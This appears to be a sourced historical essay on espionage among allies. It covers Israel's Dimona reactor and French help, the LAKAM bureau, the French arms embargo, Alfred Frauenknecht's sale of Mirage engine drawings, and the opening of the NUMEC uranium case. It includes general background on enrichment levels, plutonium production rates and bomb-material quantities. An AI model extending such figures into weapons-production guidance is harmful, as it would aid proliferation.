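# Espionage among allies over nuclear and military aircraft technology

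## What spying among allies means, and what Israel was refused in the 1960s

Espionage among allies means secretly taking information, materials or technology from a friendly state. Nuclear and aircraft technology has often been the target. Israel is the best-known recipient. It bought drawings of the Mirage engine from a Swiss engineer and obtained a shipload of uranium concentrate in Operation Plumbat. Some American officials also came to believe that Israel had the highly enriched uranium missing from a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania.

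Spying on an ally seems odd at first, because it puts the relationship at risk and a state can ask its allies for technology instead of stealing it.

Cohen and Burr (2015) recount in *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* that in July 1956 David Ernst Bergmann, the chairman of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, formally asked Washington for help with a 10-megawatt reactor and 10 tons of heavy water to run it. The American commission replied in September that it could help only under a new agreement with stricter safeguards, because such a reactor could make plutonium. (Safeguards are the accounting, inspection and reporting rules meant to catch any secret removal of nuclear material.) Israel let the matter drop. Washington had not exactly refused, but Israel's leaders wanted the option of a weapon, and help that came with inspections was not much more useful for that purpose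 than a refusal.

Here, "ally" means a state that cooperates with another on security or trade and that the other does not treat as an adversary, with or without a defence treaty. A stricter definition would exclude France, Switzerland, West Germany and the United States, since none had a mutual-defence treaty with Israel and Switzerland was neutral. Yet the chapter *France and the June 1967 War* (2012) describes France as enjoying "best ally" status in Israel from 1948. The French Senate's *France and Europe in the Middle East* says that France under the Fourth Republic, which ended in 1958, was Israel's main arms supplier and helped Israel acquire nuclear weapons. For espionage, access probably matters more than a treaty. In the summer of 1955, according to NTI's *Israel Nuclear Overview*, Israeli scientists went to work at the French nuclear centres of Saclay and Châtillon with security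 clearances.

Much spying on friends aims only to find out what the friend is doing. American and British military attachés very probably took the 1960 photographs of Israel's secret reactor site. In 1964 Canadian intelligence, which wanted to know where uranium was going, discovered that Argentina had quietly sold Israel a large amount. It told the British but was reluctant to tell the Americans, who had refused to share the results of their own visit to the reactor.

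A country that spies on an ally for its technology wants drawings, components or uranium that will let it build something it could not build before. An apology and a few expelled diplomats may settle a quarrel over eavesdropping, but they do not stop a country from using an engine design it has already stolen.

### Plutonium and highly enriched uranium

MERIP's *Recipe for an Israeli Nuclear Arsenal* (1986) lists the bare requirements for a fission bomb as political will, scientific know-how, and either enriched uranium or plutonium. Both materials are made from natural uranium. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is U-235, the isotope that splits readily and can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is U-238.

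Enrichment raises the share of U-235 in uranium. Power stations use fuel at around 3 to 5 percent and weapons need about 90 percent, as Open's *What's common between Israel and Pakistan's nuclear programmes?* explains. Uranium at 20 percent or more is called highly enriched uranium, or HEU. U-235 and U-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ in mass by only about one percent, so separating them in the 1960s took enormous plants, which only a handful of governments owned.

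The plutonium route needs no enrichment. A mill turns uranium ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, which can't be used in a bomb without further processing, and a factory makes the yellowcake into reactor fuel. Inside the reactor, U-235 atoms split and release neutrons. U-238 atoms absorb some of these neutrons and then decay over several days into plutonium-239. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons to sustain a chain reaction in natural uranium, so Israel's reactor uses heavy water, which is made with a heavier form of hydrogen. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel’s Nuclear Weapon Capability* calls heavy water essential to the reactor's chain reaction. In the final step, called reprocessing, a chemical plant dissolves the spent fuel and extracts the plutonium.

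The National Security Archive's *The Israel-Argentina Yellowcake Connection* (2013), a collection of declassified American and British papers, includes a March 1964 report by Jacob Koop, an analyst at Canada's Defence Research Board. Koop estimated that Israel needed 16 to 20 tons of uranium a year to change the reactor's fuel at least once a year. (Plutonium left in the reactor too long picks up other isotopes that make it worse for weapons.) With that supply, and with the reactor running at higher power, he expected enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year by 1966. This fits a common rule of thumb that a reactor makes a little under one gram of plutonium per megawatt of heat per day. At that rate, a 40-megawatt reactor running for 300 days would make ten or eleven kilograms, and the Nagasaki bomb contained about six.

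Reprocessing was the weak point in Koop's analysis. Israeli officials had told the Canadians about a pilot plant that could extract roughly 300 grams of plutonium a year. At that rate, it would take twenty years to extract enough for one Nagasaki-sized bomb.

A bomb made from HEU requires none of this. A few tens of kilograms are enough, with no reactor, heavy water or reprocessing plant, because someone else has already done the hard work of enriching the uranium. Israel did not finish its real reprocessing plant until 1965 and made no weapons-grade plutonium until 1966, according to *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025). Before then, a stock of HEU would have been a shortcut to a first bomb, and later a second source of bomb material. Israel therefore had a use for tens of tons of yellowcake and tens of kilograms of HEU. That gave it a motive to take the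 uranium missing from Apollo, but it is not evidence that it did.

### Dimona, and what Washington knew by 1960

Israel bought the Dimona reactor rather than stealing it. In 1955 David Ben-Gurion, who had just returned as prime minister, asked Shimon Peres, the 32-year-old director general of the Defence Ministry, to find out how Israel could build a nuclear programme capable of producing explosives. Bergmann advocated self-reliance, but Peres thought it was a waste of time to redevelop technology that already existed, so he looked for a foreign supplier who would sell the whole package.

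France's deal to supply Israel began in September 1956, when the two countries' atomic energy commissions agreed in principle on a modest research reactor. Political leaders approved it a month later at Sèvres, on the sidelines of the secret conference where France, Britain and Israel planned their attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal. The attack was a political disaster, and all three governments faced Soviet nuclear threats. According to *France and the June 1967 War*, Guy Mollet, the French prime minister, felt a moral duty to protect Israel afterwards. The planned research reactor became a large plutonium producer, roughly comparable to the French G-1 reactor at Marcoule. Peres signed the final package in October 1957 (Cohen and Burr give both the 3rd and the 30th). It included a six-storey underground reprocessing plant, which very few people on either side knew about.

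Norway supplied Israel with 20 tons of heavy water under an agreement of 25 February 1959. The water came from surplus British stock and went directly from Britain to Israel. Israel had wanted it without safeguards, but the Norwegian Foreign Ministry insisted on provisions for peaceful use, and Israel accepted them.

Cohen and Burr judge that the secrecy around Dimona was aimed mainly at the United States, the country most likely to put pressure on France. It worked for about three years, partly because an early report did not reach senior American officials. Norwegian officials told an American atomic energy official about the heavy-water sale in June 1959, but the memorandum of that conversation never got above the middle levels of the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. The embassy in Tel Aviv first heard of the reactor in late July 1960, from an employee of an American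 company that was openly building Israel a small research reactor elsewhere. In September an Israeli Treasury official, asked about the site during a helicopter tour, told the American ambassador's party that it was a textile plant. When an American representative in Paris inquired, a member of the French Atomic Energy Commission flatly denied that the commission was helping to build a power reactor in Israel.

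By December 1960 Washington knew most of the facts. A Special National Intelligence Estimate of 8 December found that Israel was building a reactor complex in the Negev desert and that "plutonium production for weapons is at least one major purpose of this effort." On 16 December the French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, admitted to the American secretary of state that France had helped, and said that France would supply the raw materials and receive any plutonium.

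A report by the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, dated 2 December 1960, stated that Israel's Dimona project included a plutonium separation plant. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, call it the only known American intelligence report of its time to get this right. The committee did not explain how it knew, and later estimates left the question open until the late 1960s. American scientists inspected Dimona eight times between 1961 and 1969 without finding the underground plant. It is still unclear whether the 1960 finding was lost or a few officials kept it to themselves.

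### LAKAM

In 1957, the year of the French deal, Israel also set up the Science Liaison Bureau, known by its Hebrew acronym LAKAM (or Lekem), to collect what the country could not buy. According to Powerbase, a wiki and so not the strongest source, Peres founded the bureau, Binyamin Blumberg was its first head, and its original purpose was to obtain technology for Dimona. The intelligence analyst John Pike writes in *Lekem* that the bureau gathered scientific and technical intelligence abroad from both open and covert sources. A rare contemporary record of the bureau is *Notes on April 1976 South African Visit* (1976), a South African military document about a visit to the organisation, held in the Wilson Center Digital Archive.

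LAKAM worked largely in friendly countries because the technology was there. Mattson, in *The NUMEC Affair*, describes it as collecting nuclear technology in the United States and connects it with the science attaché's office at the Israeli embassy in Washington. Open adds bribery and front companies to its methods. A front company poses as an ordinary commercial customer, hiding the real buyer or user of goods from both the seller and the official who approves the export. Israel disbanded the bureau in 1986 after the arrest of Jonathan Pollard, an American naval intelligence employee who had sold it large numbers of classified documents.

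Israel created LAKAM in 1957, when France was giving it about as much nuclear help as one state has ever given another. That timing is hard to square with the simplest explanation, that Israel stole because its friends turned it down, although the United States had attached conditions in 1956. Perhaps Peres did not expect France's generosity to last.

### The end of French uranium

Charles de Gaulle came to power in 1958, and within five years the French Foreign Ministry was trying to get some control over what Dimona made.

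France is usually said to have stopped supplying uranium to Israel in the spring of 1963, but the date is uncertain. The National Security Archive editors write that the ministry "apparently" cut off the supply then, inferring this from American embassy cables sent months later. Two other pieces of evidence are consistent with that date. Martins, in *The conflicts in the Near and Middle East*, cites a secret letter of 4 April 1963 from Couve de Murville to the French Atomic Energy Commission, in connection with French and British sales of weapons and uranium to the region. On 25 May, a senior French diplomat told the director of the CIA that Israel had tried to buy uranium without safeguards from Gabon, a former French colony, and that France had blocked the sale by buying the uranium itself.

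"Cut off" may also be too strong. By early 1964 France intended to keep restricting the supply until Israel agreed to buy only from France, which would give Paris "some control over the situation." The 1957 agreement required Israel to return its spent fuel to France, but it was loosely drafted and did not forbid Israel from using other countries' uranium in the reactor. In June 1964 the French diplomat Jean-Marie Soutou was still threatening a "denial" of further aid if Israel bought elsewhere, so some aid presumably remained. The safest reading is that France restricted the supply from about the spring of 1963, was still doing so a year later, and would have lifted the restrictions in return for an exclusive contract.

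Israel would not sign one. A French official told the American embassy in January 1964 that Dimona could run for only a few weeks without new fuel. By then Argentina had contracted, in late 1963, to sell Israel 80 to 100 tons of yellowcake. The Argentines asked only for a promise of peaceful use, with no reports or inspections.

The Argentine purchase would last only about two years. The concentrate held perhaps 70 to 85 tons of uranium. Koop's figure of 16 to 20 tons a year assumed roughly one change of fuel annually, but Cohen and Burr report in their 2025 article that Israel reprocessed the reactor core every six months. A British diplomat in 1965 put Israel's total purchases at 190 tons, which would last about five years at that rate. These rough calculations put the next shortage somewhere in the second half of the 1960s.

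### The arms embargo of 1967 and 1969

An embargo is a supplier government's refusal to deliver arms or materials, including goods already ordered. France imposed an arms embargo on Israel in two stages, which writers often treat as one.

On 2 June 1967, de Gaulle declared that France would not support the first state to use arms, according to a survey of French opinion on the Six-Day War (Ifop, 2018). Israel attacked on 5 June. Sources differ on when the embargo began. Martins dates a general ban on arms sales to both sides to 3 June, while Ifop says France suspended deliveries as soon as the fighting started. Israel did not receive the 50 Mirage fighter-bombers it had ordered and paid for, which stayed in a French warehouse.

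This first stage of the embargo had a major exception, because France kept selling spare parts for the aircraft Israel already flew, as JTA's *See French Embargo on War Materiel As Move to Weaken Israel* (1969) shows. That is presumably why *France and the June 1967 War* says the embargo "was not effective until 1969."

On 28 December 1968, Israeli commandos destroyed 13 airliners at Beirut airport in reprisal for an attack on an El Al plane in Athens. De Gaulle responded by extending France's arms embargo on Israel to cover everything, including spare parts and ammunition, from 4 January 1969. He decided this without consulting any ministers, according to sources quoted in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, and the Israelis found out when French customs officers began stopping shipments.

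An Israeli embassy spokesman in Paris said the ban could ground the air force within "a matter of months," though JTA also reported that Israel had stocked up on parts in advance. The United States had just agreed to sell Israel 50 Phantom jets, so Israel still had another supplier of aircraft. But much of its air force was French, and the Phantom sale would not provide parts for its Mirages.

Drawings offered Israel a possible way to get around the French embargo. A firm licensed to manufacture a foreign design receives the full drawings and tooling instructions. France had licensed the Mirage to Switzerland, so people outside France who were not bound by the embargo had a complete set of papers for the engine.

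## The Mirage engine drawings: Alfred Frauenknecht and Israel, 1967 to 1971

In 1968 and 1969 Alfred Frauenknecht, an engineer at the Swiss company Sulzer, sold Israel the manufacturing drawings for the Mirage fighter's engine. He confessed and a Swiss court convicted him, so there is little doubt about the theft. It is much less clear how badly Israel needed the drawings, because people in France may have quietly helped with the rest of the aircraft.

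### Why Sulzer had the drawings

Switzerland tested five foreign fighters in 1958 and 1959. Freudiger (2016), in *Ausgemusterte Mittel der Schweizer Luftwaffe*, a history of the Swiss air force's retired equipment, reports that the evaluators slightly preferred the American Grumman Supertiger. But it was expensive, and the American forces did not want it, so nobody was going to mass-produce it. The French air force had already ordered the Mirage III, and the French factory was nearby and used the same units of measurement as the Swiss.

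In 1961 the Swiss government asked parliament for 871 million francs to buy 100 Mirages, with Swiss firms building both the airframe and the engine under licence. Costs overran by 66 percent, Switzerland cut the order to 57 aircraft, and the head of the air force lost his job, but licensed production went ahead. According to Freudiger, Switzerland was the first country that Dassault, the French firm that designed the Mirage III, licensed to build it.

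Pilatus built Mirage fuselages in Stans, the federal aircraft works in Emmen assembled the aircraft, and Sulzer Brothers of Winterthur worked on the engine, the Atar 9C. The state-owned French engine maker Snecma designed the Atar, although press reports of the affair usually say Sulzer held its licence from Dassault. Sulzer had no obvious reason to keep drawings of the wings or the fuselage.

A licensed manufacturer needs drawings, which give an engine's materials and tolerances, and tooling instructions, which give the manufacturing steps. The Atar 9C had a nine-stage compressor and a two-stage turbine. At full power it turned at 8,400 revolutions a minute, and the gas entering the turbine was at 890 °C. Israel already flew Mirages, so its engineers could take an Atar apart and measure every blade. But they could not learn from these measurements how the factory had heat-treated the metal,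 how far a new blade could safely depart from its nominal size, or which tools and sequence of cuts would consistently produce good blades. With both the drawings and the tooling instructions, a competent engine shop can skip years of trial and error.

The Swiss papers also covered the right engine, the Atar 9C. Israel's existing Mirages had an earlier version of the Atar, but the Mirage 5, which Israel had ordered and France was withholding, used the 9C.

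Sulzer may not have had a complete set of drawings, although most accounts assume it did. Freudiger describes the firm's work as partial licence production and also lists Snecma's factory at Villaroche as a manufacturer of the Swiss engines. Still, the set was presumably close to complete, because a firm that assembles an engine usually needs drawings of the parts it buys as well as those it makes.

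Freudiger dates the series production of the Swiss fighters to between 1965 and 1967, so it had ended by the autumn of 1968. Sulzer would still have needed its papers for repairs and spare parts, but far fewer people were probably consulting the drawings each day. That may be partly why nobody noticed the drawings being removed.

### What Frauenknecht sold, and when

Frauenknecht was 43 when the affair became public in 1969. He headed a technical department at Sulzer, according to a Jewish Telegraphic Agency report on a statement by Hans Walder, the Swiss attorney general. Walder said the missing material consisted of detailed plans, models and tooling instructions for manufacturing the engine of the Mirage III S, the Swiss version of the fighter. The Israelis began receiving the material in the autumn of 1968.

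Little is documented about how Frauenknecht came into contact with the Israelis. According to popular histories of Israeli intelligence, he met Israeli officers at gatherings of Mirage users, which is plausible for a man in his job. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that the Swiss authorities linked him to Colonel Zvi Alon, the Israeli military attaché in Bern, and to Alon's predecessor. If the authorities were right about the predecessor, the relationship began before Alon's posting.

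It is also unclear which Israeli service ran the operation. The ANU Museum in Tel Aviv calls Frauenknecht an enlisted agent of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, while other writers credit LAKAM, the bureau that collected foreign technology. *Die Schweizer Diplomatie auf dem Pulverfass des Nahen Ostens 1945–1975* (Steiner and Zala, 2019), a study of Swiss diplomacy in the Middle East based on government documents, refers only to "the Israeli secret service". A military attaché could have worked with either the Mossad or LAKAM.

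France kept selling Mirage spare parts to Israel until January 1969, and by Walder's account the engine drawings had been reaching Israel since the previous autumn. These dates do not quite fit Steiner and Zala's account, in which France stopped delivering spare parts after the Six-Day War and Frauenknecht then supplied the plans. When the drawings began to arrive, France was mainly withholding the 50 new Mirages. Israel was therefore collecting the means to manufacture an engine while it could still buy parts for the engines it had. Either it expected the embargo to get worse, or it had already decided to build the aircraft itself.

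According to *Mirage Plans* (1971), a Reuters dispatch printed in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, Frauenknecht admitted selling some 200,000 secret documents, which weighed more than two tons and filled 20 big cases. Walder had also spoken of 20 crates. These figures are fairly consistent. Two tons divided by 200,000 is ten grams, about the weight of a sheet of A3 paper, and each crate would have held 10,000 sheets and weighed 100 kilograms, although the models must have made up some of the weight. One engine is unlikely to have had 200,000 different drawings, so the total probably includes process sheets, parts lists and duplicates.

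Reports of the payment conflict. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency, reporting the verdict in April 1971, put it at 860,000 Swiss francs, or $200,000. The Reuters dispatch from the day before the verdict gave the figure as 85,000 francs, about $18,000. The larger figure is almost certainly right. Walder had cited $200,000 in 1969, the prosecutor used the same figure at the trial, and a defence lawyer complained afterwards that the authorities had confiscated the $200,000. Reuters, or someone who later handled the dispatch, probably dropped a digit.

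Israel paid $200,000 for the drawings, or about a dollar a sheet. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency put the price of the 50 undelivered Mirages at $200 million, or $4 million each. If that figure is correct, the whole engine archive cost Israel a twentieth of the price of one aircraft.

### The story of the burned drawings

According to popular histories, Frauenknecht got two tons of secret Atar engine drawings out of Sulzer by persuading the company to copy them onto microfilm and burn the originals to save storage space. In this account, his cousin drove the crates to the municipal incinerator. On the way, the two men swapped the drawings for worthless paper, burned that instead, and took the real drawings to a warehouse near the German border. A warehouse employee drove the drawings into West Germany until his bosses found a crate and called the police.

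Some of this fits the record. Frauenknecht did have a cousin, Joseph, whom Reuters described as a 38-year-old chauffeur. The prosecution charged Joseph with complicity. A swap would also explain why Sulzer raised no alarm, since the company would have believed the missing drawings had been burned.

Other details are hard to reconcile. The court acquitted the cousin, who could have driven the crates without knowing what was in them, but then he was not a partner in swapping them. Walder's list of stolen goods included models, which nobody would put on microfilm. Walder also said that Frauenknecht had smuggled the crates across the Rhine by barge, not that someone had driven them over the border.

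The swap is also missing from the accounts closest to the case. The agency reports of Walder's statement and of the trial do not mention it, and Steiner and Zala, in their short summary, write only that Frauenknecht delivered the plans. This is not strong evidence against the swap, because a prosecutor has good reasons not to explain in public how a secret archive was emptied. But wire reporters would probably have included such a striking detail if they had heard it. The swap may well have happened in some form. The Swiss authorities gave a simpler account in public, in which the papers left the Winterthur plant, crossed the Rhine in crates, and reached Israeli agents in West Germany.

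The museum's version also conflicts with Walder's account. In it, a carton of documents with full plans for building the Mirage 5 arrives at Mossad headquarters less than a year after the 1967 embargo began. Walder described 20 crates of plans for an engine, with the first delivery more than a year after the embargo began.

### The arrest and the Swiss response

Swiss police arrested Frauenknecht on 23 September 1969, and Walder made the accusations public three days later. Israeli officials in Jerusalem said they had no knowledge of him.

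At first the Swiss Foreign Ministry told reporters that it had made no diplomatic approach to Israel. Within about ten days, on 6 October, Switzerland sent Israel a note accusing Alon of involvement, and it expelled him. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Israel Tells Swiss Charges Against Aide in Alleged Jet Plans Theft* reports that Gideon Rafael, the director general of the Israeli Foreign Ministry, handed the Swiss ambassador a reply that called the charges "unwarranted" and regretted the expulsion. The reply denied any knowledge of embassy staff doing anything to harm Swiss security.

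Israel admitted nothing, even after Frauenknecht, who sold the drawings, was arrested and confessed. An admission would have caused it trouble with both Switzerland and France, because the drawings were Swiss secrets and French property.

Steiner and Zala write that the affair embarrassed Switzerland above all in front of the Arab states. Switzerland was neutral and had banned all exports of war material to the Middle East since 1955, but its public openly sided with Israel. On 6 June 1967, the second day of the Six-Day War, eight Arab heads of mission went together to the Swiss foreign minister to protest that a government statement favoured Israel. In February 1969 Palestinian gunmen attacked an El Al airliner at Zurich airport, and Arab governments accused the Zurich authorities of bias in the criminal case that followed. Seven months later it emerged that the Israeli air force had been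 getting engine drawings from a Swiss factory.

The Swiss officer corps also sympathized with Israel. It admired Israel's victory and wanted regular exchanges with the Israeli army to learn from it. Frauenknecht's feelings about Israel were ordinary for a Swiss of his time, so a security officer looking for unusual opinions would probably not have noticed him.

Like Frauenknecht, the Swiss arms manufacturer Oerlikon-Bührle got around the export ban. It had been selling weapons abroad with forged papers about who would receive them. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Arms manufacturer on trial*, the Swiss Justice Ministry put the firm's illegal exports at 88.7 million francs, including 19.5 million to Israel. The exports to Israel were worth more than twenty times what Israel paid Frauenknecht. South Africa bought much more, at 52.7 million, and a little went to Egypt, so Bührle's motive was evidently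 business rather than sympathy for Israel.

In February 1970 the Swiss government adopted a new rule that nobody was to publish names in spy cases involving foreign embassy staff without the Foreign Ministry's consent. The rule appears in the Federal Council's *Beschlussprotokoll II der 6. Sitzung des Bundesrates vom 11.2.1970* (1970), a record of cabinet decisions. The summary of the decision does not mention Frauenknecht or Alon. It came four months after Alon's name had appeared in newspapers around the world, so a connection is likely but not proven.

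Alon's expulsion seems to have been the only diplomatic consequence. The Swiss foreign minister visited Jerusalem and Tel Aviv in September 1973 and met Prime Minister Golda Meir. Steiner and Zala describe relations with Israel later in the decade as still excellent, and Israel was Switzerland's second-largest customer in the Middle East, after Iran.

### The trial

Frauenknecht went on trial before five judges in Lausanne in April 1971. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's report of the verdict calls them military judges, but according to Reuters, and to Steiner and Zala, the Federal Court tried the case. The confusion probably arose because the prosecution brought the treason charge under the military penal code.

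The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that the prosecutor, Jacob Muller, asked for Frauenknecht to serve seven years at hard labour for treason, or six if the court convicted him only of the lesser charge of passing on military and economic information. The maximum was twenty years. Muller suggested a suspended sentence of ten months for Frauenknecht's cousin.

Muller argued that the damage was to Switzerland's reputation as a licensee. He told the court that after this affair the country would have "great difficulty" obtaining modern weapons, technical know-how or licences to build aircraft. The argument is reasonable, because a company that licenses a design has to trust every employee of the foreign firm who has access to it, and cannot vet or supervise any of them.

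The prediction seems to have been too gloomy, at least about France. Snecma and Dassault may have been angry in private, but Freudiger records that Switzerland later bought four more two-seat Mirages. The last arrived in 1983, and France built it with an engine from the Swiss reserve stock.

Frauenknecht admitted the sale but denied that it broke Swiss law. One of his lawyers, Ernst Bucher, argued that it had done no harm, because many countries that owned or built Mirages had the same information. The argument had some merit, since Australia, for example, was also building Mirages under licence. But owning an aircraft does not give a country the manufacturing drawings, and the countries that did hold drawings had promised not to share them, so they were still valuable to a country without authorised access.

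According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, his other lawyer, Manfred Kuhn, made the bolder argument that the legal duty to assist a person in danger came before all other considerations and applied to states as well as individuals. Frauenknecht had believed Israel was in danger because France was withholding 50 aircraft that Israel had paid for.

*Alfred Frauenknecht; Convicted of Selling Jet Secrets to Israel*, a 1991 obituary in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Frauenknecht, who was not Jewish, told the court he felt morally obliged to help the Jewish people. He was worried that the Soviet Union was rebuilding Egypt's forces while Israel was under an embargo. He seems to have believed this argument, but it fits poorly with the facts that he began deliveries more than a year after Israel had won the war and took money for them. If a court accepted the argument, any employee with access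 to military secrets could decide for himself which foreign countries deserved them.

On 23 April 1971 the court convicted Frauenknecht of economic espionage and treason and sentenced him to four and a half years at hard labour. It also took away his civil rights for two years and recommended that the army expel him. The judges found that greed had not driven him, but that he had been interested in becoming rich.

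Frauenknecht already sympathized with Israel, and the money probably gave him a reason to act on that sympathy and to keep going for months. His lawyer, Kuhn, seems to have still thought of him as a benefactor. After the verdict, Kuhn told the Jewish Telegraphic Agency that, with the payment gone, he hoped Israel and Jews around the world would support Frauenknecht and his wife.

### The Nesher and the question of who built it

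People usually connect the theft with the Nesher, an Israeli-built copy of the Mirage 5. The state-owned Israel Aircraft Industries (IAI) delivered the first one to the air force in May 1971, less than a month after Frauenknecht's conviction. By February 1974 it had delivered 51 single-seat fighters and 10 two-seat trainers. The Nesher had the same airframe as the Mirage 5, an Atar engine and Israeli electronics.

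MiGFlug's *IAI Nesher and Kfir* (2026), an aviation history article, describes three accounts of where the design came from and says that nobody has ever reconciled them. Officially, Israel already had a complete set of Mirage drawings before the embargo. In the famous version, the Mossad got the blueprints from the Swiss engineer at Sulzer. The aviation writers Doug Dildy and Pablo Calcaterra argue instead that Dassault quietly supplied Israel with airframe components and with the jigs and fixtures for putting them together. (Jigs and fixtures are the frames that hold parts in exact position during assembly.)

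Contrary to the best-known account, Frauenknecht could not have given Israel the plans for a Mirage 5 unless he had a source outside Sulzer, which nobody in the Swiss case alleged. He worked for Sulzer as an engine company, while Emmen and Pilatus built the Swiss airframes, which were for the Mirage III S. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's reports from the trial and Walder's statement both refer to plans for the Atar engine, although the agency wrote after the verdict that Frauenknecht had sold material documenting the manufacture of the Mirage 3-C, as if it covered the whole aircraft.

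So the airframe drawings came from somewhere else. The official account is believable because Dassault had developed the Mirage 5 at Israel's request. The Israeli air force usually flew in clear weather and was willing to trade the main radar for more range and bombs. David Ivry, a former commander of the Israeli air force, has objected to the romantic story of the stolen blueprints, pointing out that Israeli engineers had worked closely with the French on the Mirage's ground-attack features. But helping to specify an aircraft would not by itself have given Israel the drawings for every rib and bracket. Israel also had an obvious interest in saying it had obtained the plans honestly.

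A retired IAI executive called the Nesher a build-to-print agreement, meaning that IAI built it exactly to someone else's drawings. The other party was probably Dassault. Dildy and Calcaterra date the sale of a manufacturing licence to January 1968, a year before the embargo became total, with the American company North American Rockwell as IAI's partner. They also say that the first airframes came directly from France, without engines, weapons, electronics or ejection seats.

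The timing gives this account some support. The first flight of a Nesher prototype is usually dated to September 1969, the month of Frauenknecht's arrest, about a year after his first delivery and eight or nine months after the full embargo. A company that had never built a supersonic fighter would have struggled to make all the tooling, produce the parts and assemble an aircraft in that time. The schedule is much more plausible if the company had a French shell and French jigs.

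Some enthusiasts claim that France secretly sent Israel complete Mirage 5s in disassembled form. In an online forum, Spinners and Gepard (2016) discuss an American technician's account in the German magazine *Fliegerrevue*. The technician said he had flown to a French airfield in a C-141, a large American military transport, and found Mirage 5s already taken apart. He said the crew flew them to Israel, where Israeli and French technicians reassembled them. A contributor to *Mirages I*, a thread on another aviation forum, describes a second witness, who saw American technicians assembling the aircraft at IAI. The contributor also cites a photograph of the maker's plate on the first aircraft, now in the Israeli air force museum, as proof that it came from France.

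The plate is the best evidence because anyone can inspect it, but it shows only where one aircraft came from. The forum contributor complains that even serious researchers accept a French origin for the first Nesher and no others, though the plate alone supports little more than that. The technicians' stories are second- or third-hand.

Other evidence suggests that the embargoed aircraft were not secretly delivered, at least before 1970. LittleSis' *State of Israel and Dassault Aviation S.A. have/had a generic relationship* reproduces a January 1970 press interview with Marcel Dassault, the company's founder. He confirmed that the 50 Mirages were still in France with French air force units, and that Israelis often flew and maintained them. That same month, according to a summary in the UMD Digital Archive, the South African ambassador in Cologne reported on a meeting with a representative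 of the German aircraft maker Dornier about a possible South African purchase of Mirages for re-export to Israel. Such a scheme would have had little point if Israel was already receiving Mirages from France in crates.

Sceptics also ask why the United States would risk a quarrel with France to airlift French fighters when it was openly selling Israel its own Phantoms. The objection is fair, but it is weaker against the claim that France helped with parts and tooling, which would not have required American military aircraft.

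The number of single-seat Neshers, 51, is close to the 50 Mirages that France held back. The Neshers may have been largely the same aircraft under a new name, but it is equally possible that Israel had planned for a fleet of about 50 and built what it needed.

Marcel Dassault perhaps revealed more than he intended with this remark. For two and a half years after France stopped the delivery, Israeli pilots flew these aircraft and Israeli mechanics opened them up. Israel therefore had close access to the finished Mirage 5 even without stolen drawings. The embargo kept the aircraft in France but did not end daily contact between the French and Israelis.

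### What the engine drawings were worth

None of the evidence that Dassault helped Israel applies to the engine. Dassault did not make the Atar, and the first French airframes reportedly arrived without one. Israel could fly a Nesher prototype with an engine it already owned, but it could not keep a fleet of 61 flying that way for long, because its older Mirages also needed the existing engines and spares.

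Dildy and Calcaterra, who do not believe that Israel stole the airframe, say that it got detailed information on the Atar engine through Sulzer. In their account, IAI built Atars independently using the Swiss drawings, along with engines from Israel's own Mirages that it could take apart and study. Most likely, then, the airframe came from French cooperation, with or without a formal licence, and the engine know-how came at least partly from Frauenknecht.

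The theft would then have mattered a good deal, but for a narrower purpose than the legend claims. It may have mattered even more for repairs than for new aircraft. The drawings had been arriving for several months by the time France stopped selling spare parts. The older Mirages had a different version of the Atar, but the two versions presumably shared many parts. A repair shop can use tooling instructions for compressor blades or bearings straight away, long before anyone can build a whole engine.

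It is unclear how many Atars Israel built, or whether Snecma, or someone at Snecma, helped Israel as Dassault is supposed to have done. If either did, the Swiss drawings were useful but not essential. But Israel paid $200,000 for them and put an attaché at risk for many months, which suggests that in 1968 it did not think it could count on getting the same papers from France.

Israel flew the Neshers in the 1973 Yom Kippur War, and their pilots claimed over a hundred victories. It retired the aircraft soon afterwards and sold most of the rest to Argentina, which lost eleven of them fighting Britain in the Falklands in 1982.

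Their successor, the Kfir, inherited the Mirage airframe but had an American engine, the General Electric J79, although it is often described as another product of the stolen drawings. Israel began receiving Phantoms, which used the same engine, in 1969, and got a licence with them to build the J79 at home. According to MiGFlug, the J79 produced 79.6 kilonewtons of thrust with its afterburner on. The Atar 9C produced about 59, so the J79 was roughly a third more powerful.

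To fit the engine, IAI shortened and widened the rear fuselage, enlarged the air intakes, added an inlet at the base of the fin to cool the afterburner, and wrapped the engine in a titanium heat shield. The prototype flew in June 1973, the air force began using the Kfir in 1975, and IAI built about 220 of them. Frauenknecht's drawings were no use for the Kfir's engine. Any advantage they had given Israel in making new engines lasted only a few years, until a friendly government licensed a better one.

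Unlike the stolen drawings, the licence restricted exports. Because the J79 was an American design, Israel needed State Department approval for every Kfir export. The Carter administration twice blocked a sale of 24 aircraft to Ecuador, worth around $150 million. But in 1978 Israel delivered 26 of its old Neshers to Argentina. Their Atar engines needed no American licence, so Washington could not block the sale that way.

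## The missing uranium at Apollo, Pennsylvania: what the accounts show

Between 1957 and 1978 a nuclear fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, lost track of more than 300 kilograms of U-235. Nobody seriously disputes the shortage, but accounts differ on whether someone stole the uranium, possibly for Israel, or the plant lost it a few grams at a time in drains, chimneys and rubbish pits.

### The company and its uranium

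The plant belonged to the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation, or NUMEC, which the chemist Zalman Shapiro founded in 1957. According to Mattson, Shapiro had played a key role in developing the reactor for the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine. Apollo Industries, which invested in NUMEC at the start, was headed by Morton Chatkin, Ivan Novick and David Lowenthal. Novick later led the Zionist Organization of America, and Lowenthal had helped to resettle Holocaust survivors in Israel. The oil company Atlantic Richfield bought NUMEC in 1967, and Babcock & Wilcox, a reactor manufacturer, took it over in 1971.

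NUMEC converted uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process, into oxides and carbides for reactor fuel. Its customers included the US Navy's reactor programme, which used very highly enriched uranium. NUMEC also recovered uranium from its own and other companies' scrap.

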